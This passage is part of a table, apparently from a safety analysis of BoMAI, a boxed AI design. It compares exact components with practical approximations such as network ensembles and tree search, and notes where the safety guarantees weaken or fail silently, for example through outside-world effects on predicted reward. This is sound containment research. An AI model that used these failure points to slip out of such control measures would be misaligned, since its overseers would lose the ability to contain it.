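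| The prior decides between equally accurate models | The network's way of generalising | Largest effect of outside events on predicted reward, over every plan | No effect while predictions about both policies stay accurate | Can fail with no error on past data |
| BoMAI calculates information gain over all models | Disagreement among several networks | Chance that all the networks share a mistake | May fail if the mentor leaves too early | No direct role in the safety proof |
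| Exact planning | Tree search with random rollouts | Shortfall in predicted reward | Falls further by the shortfall | The search adds mistakes, but they do not serve a goal |
| Exact planning | Tree search guided by trained networks | Shortfall, and whether the choice between similar plans depends on outside effects | Falls further by the shortfall | Can fail at any shortfall, including zero if plans tie |
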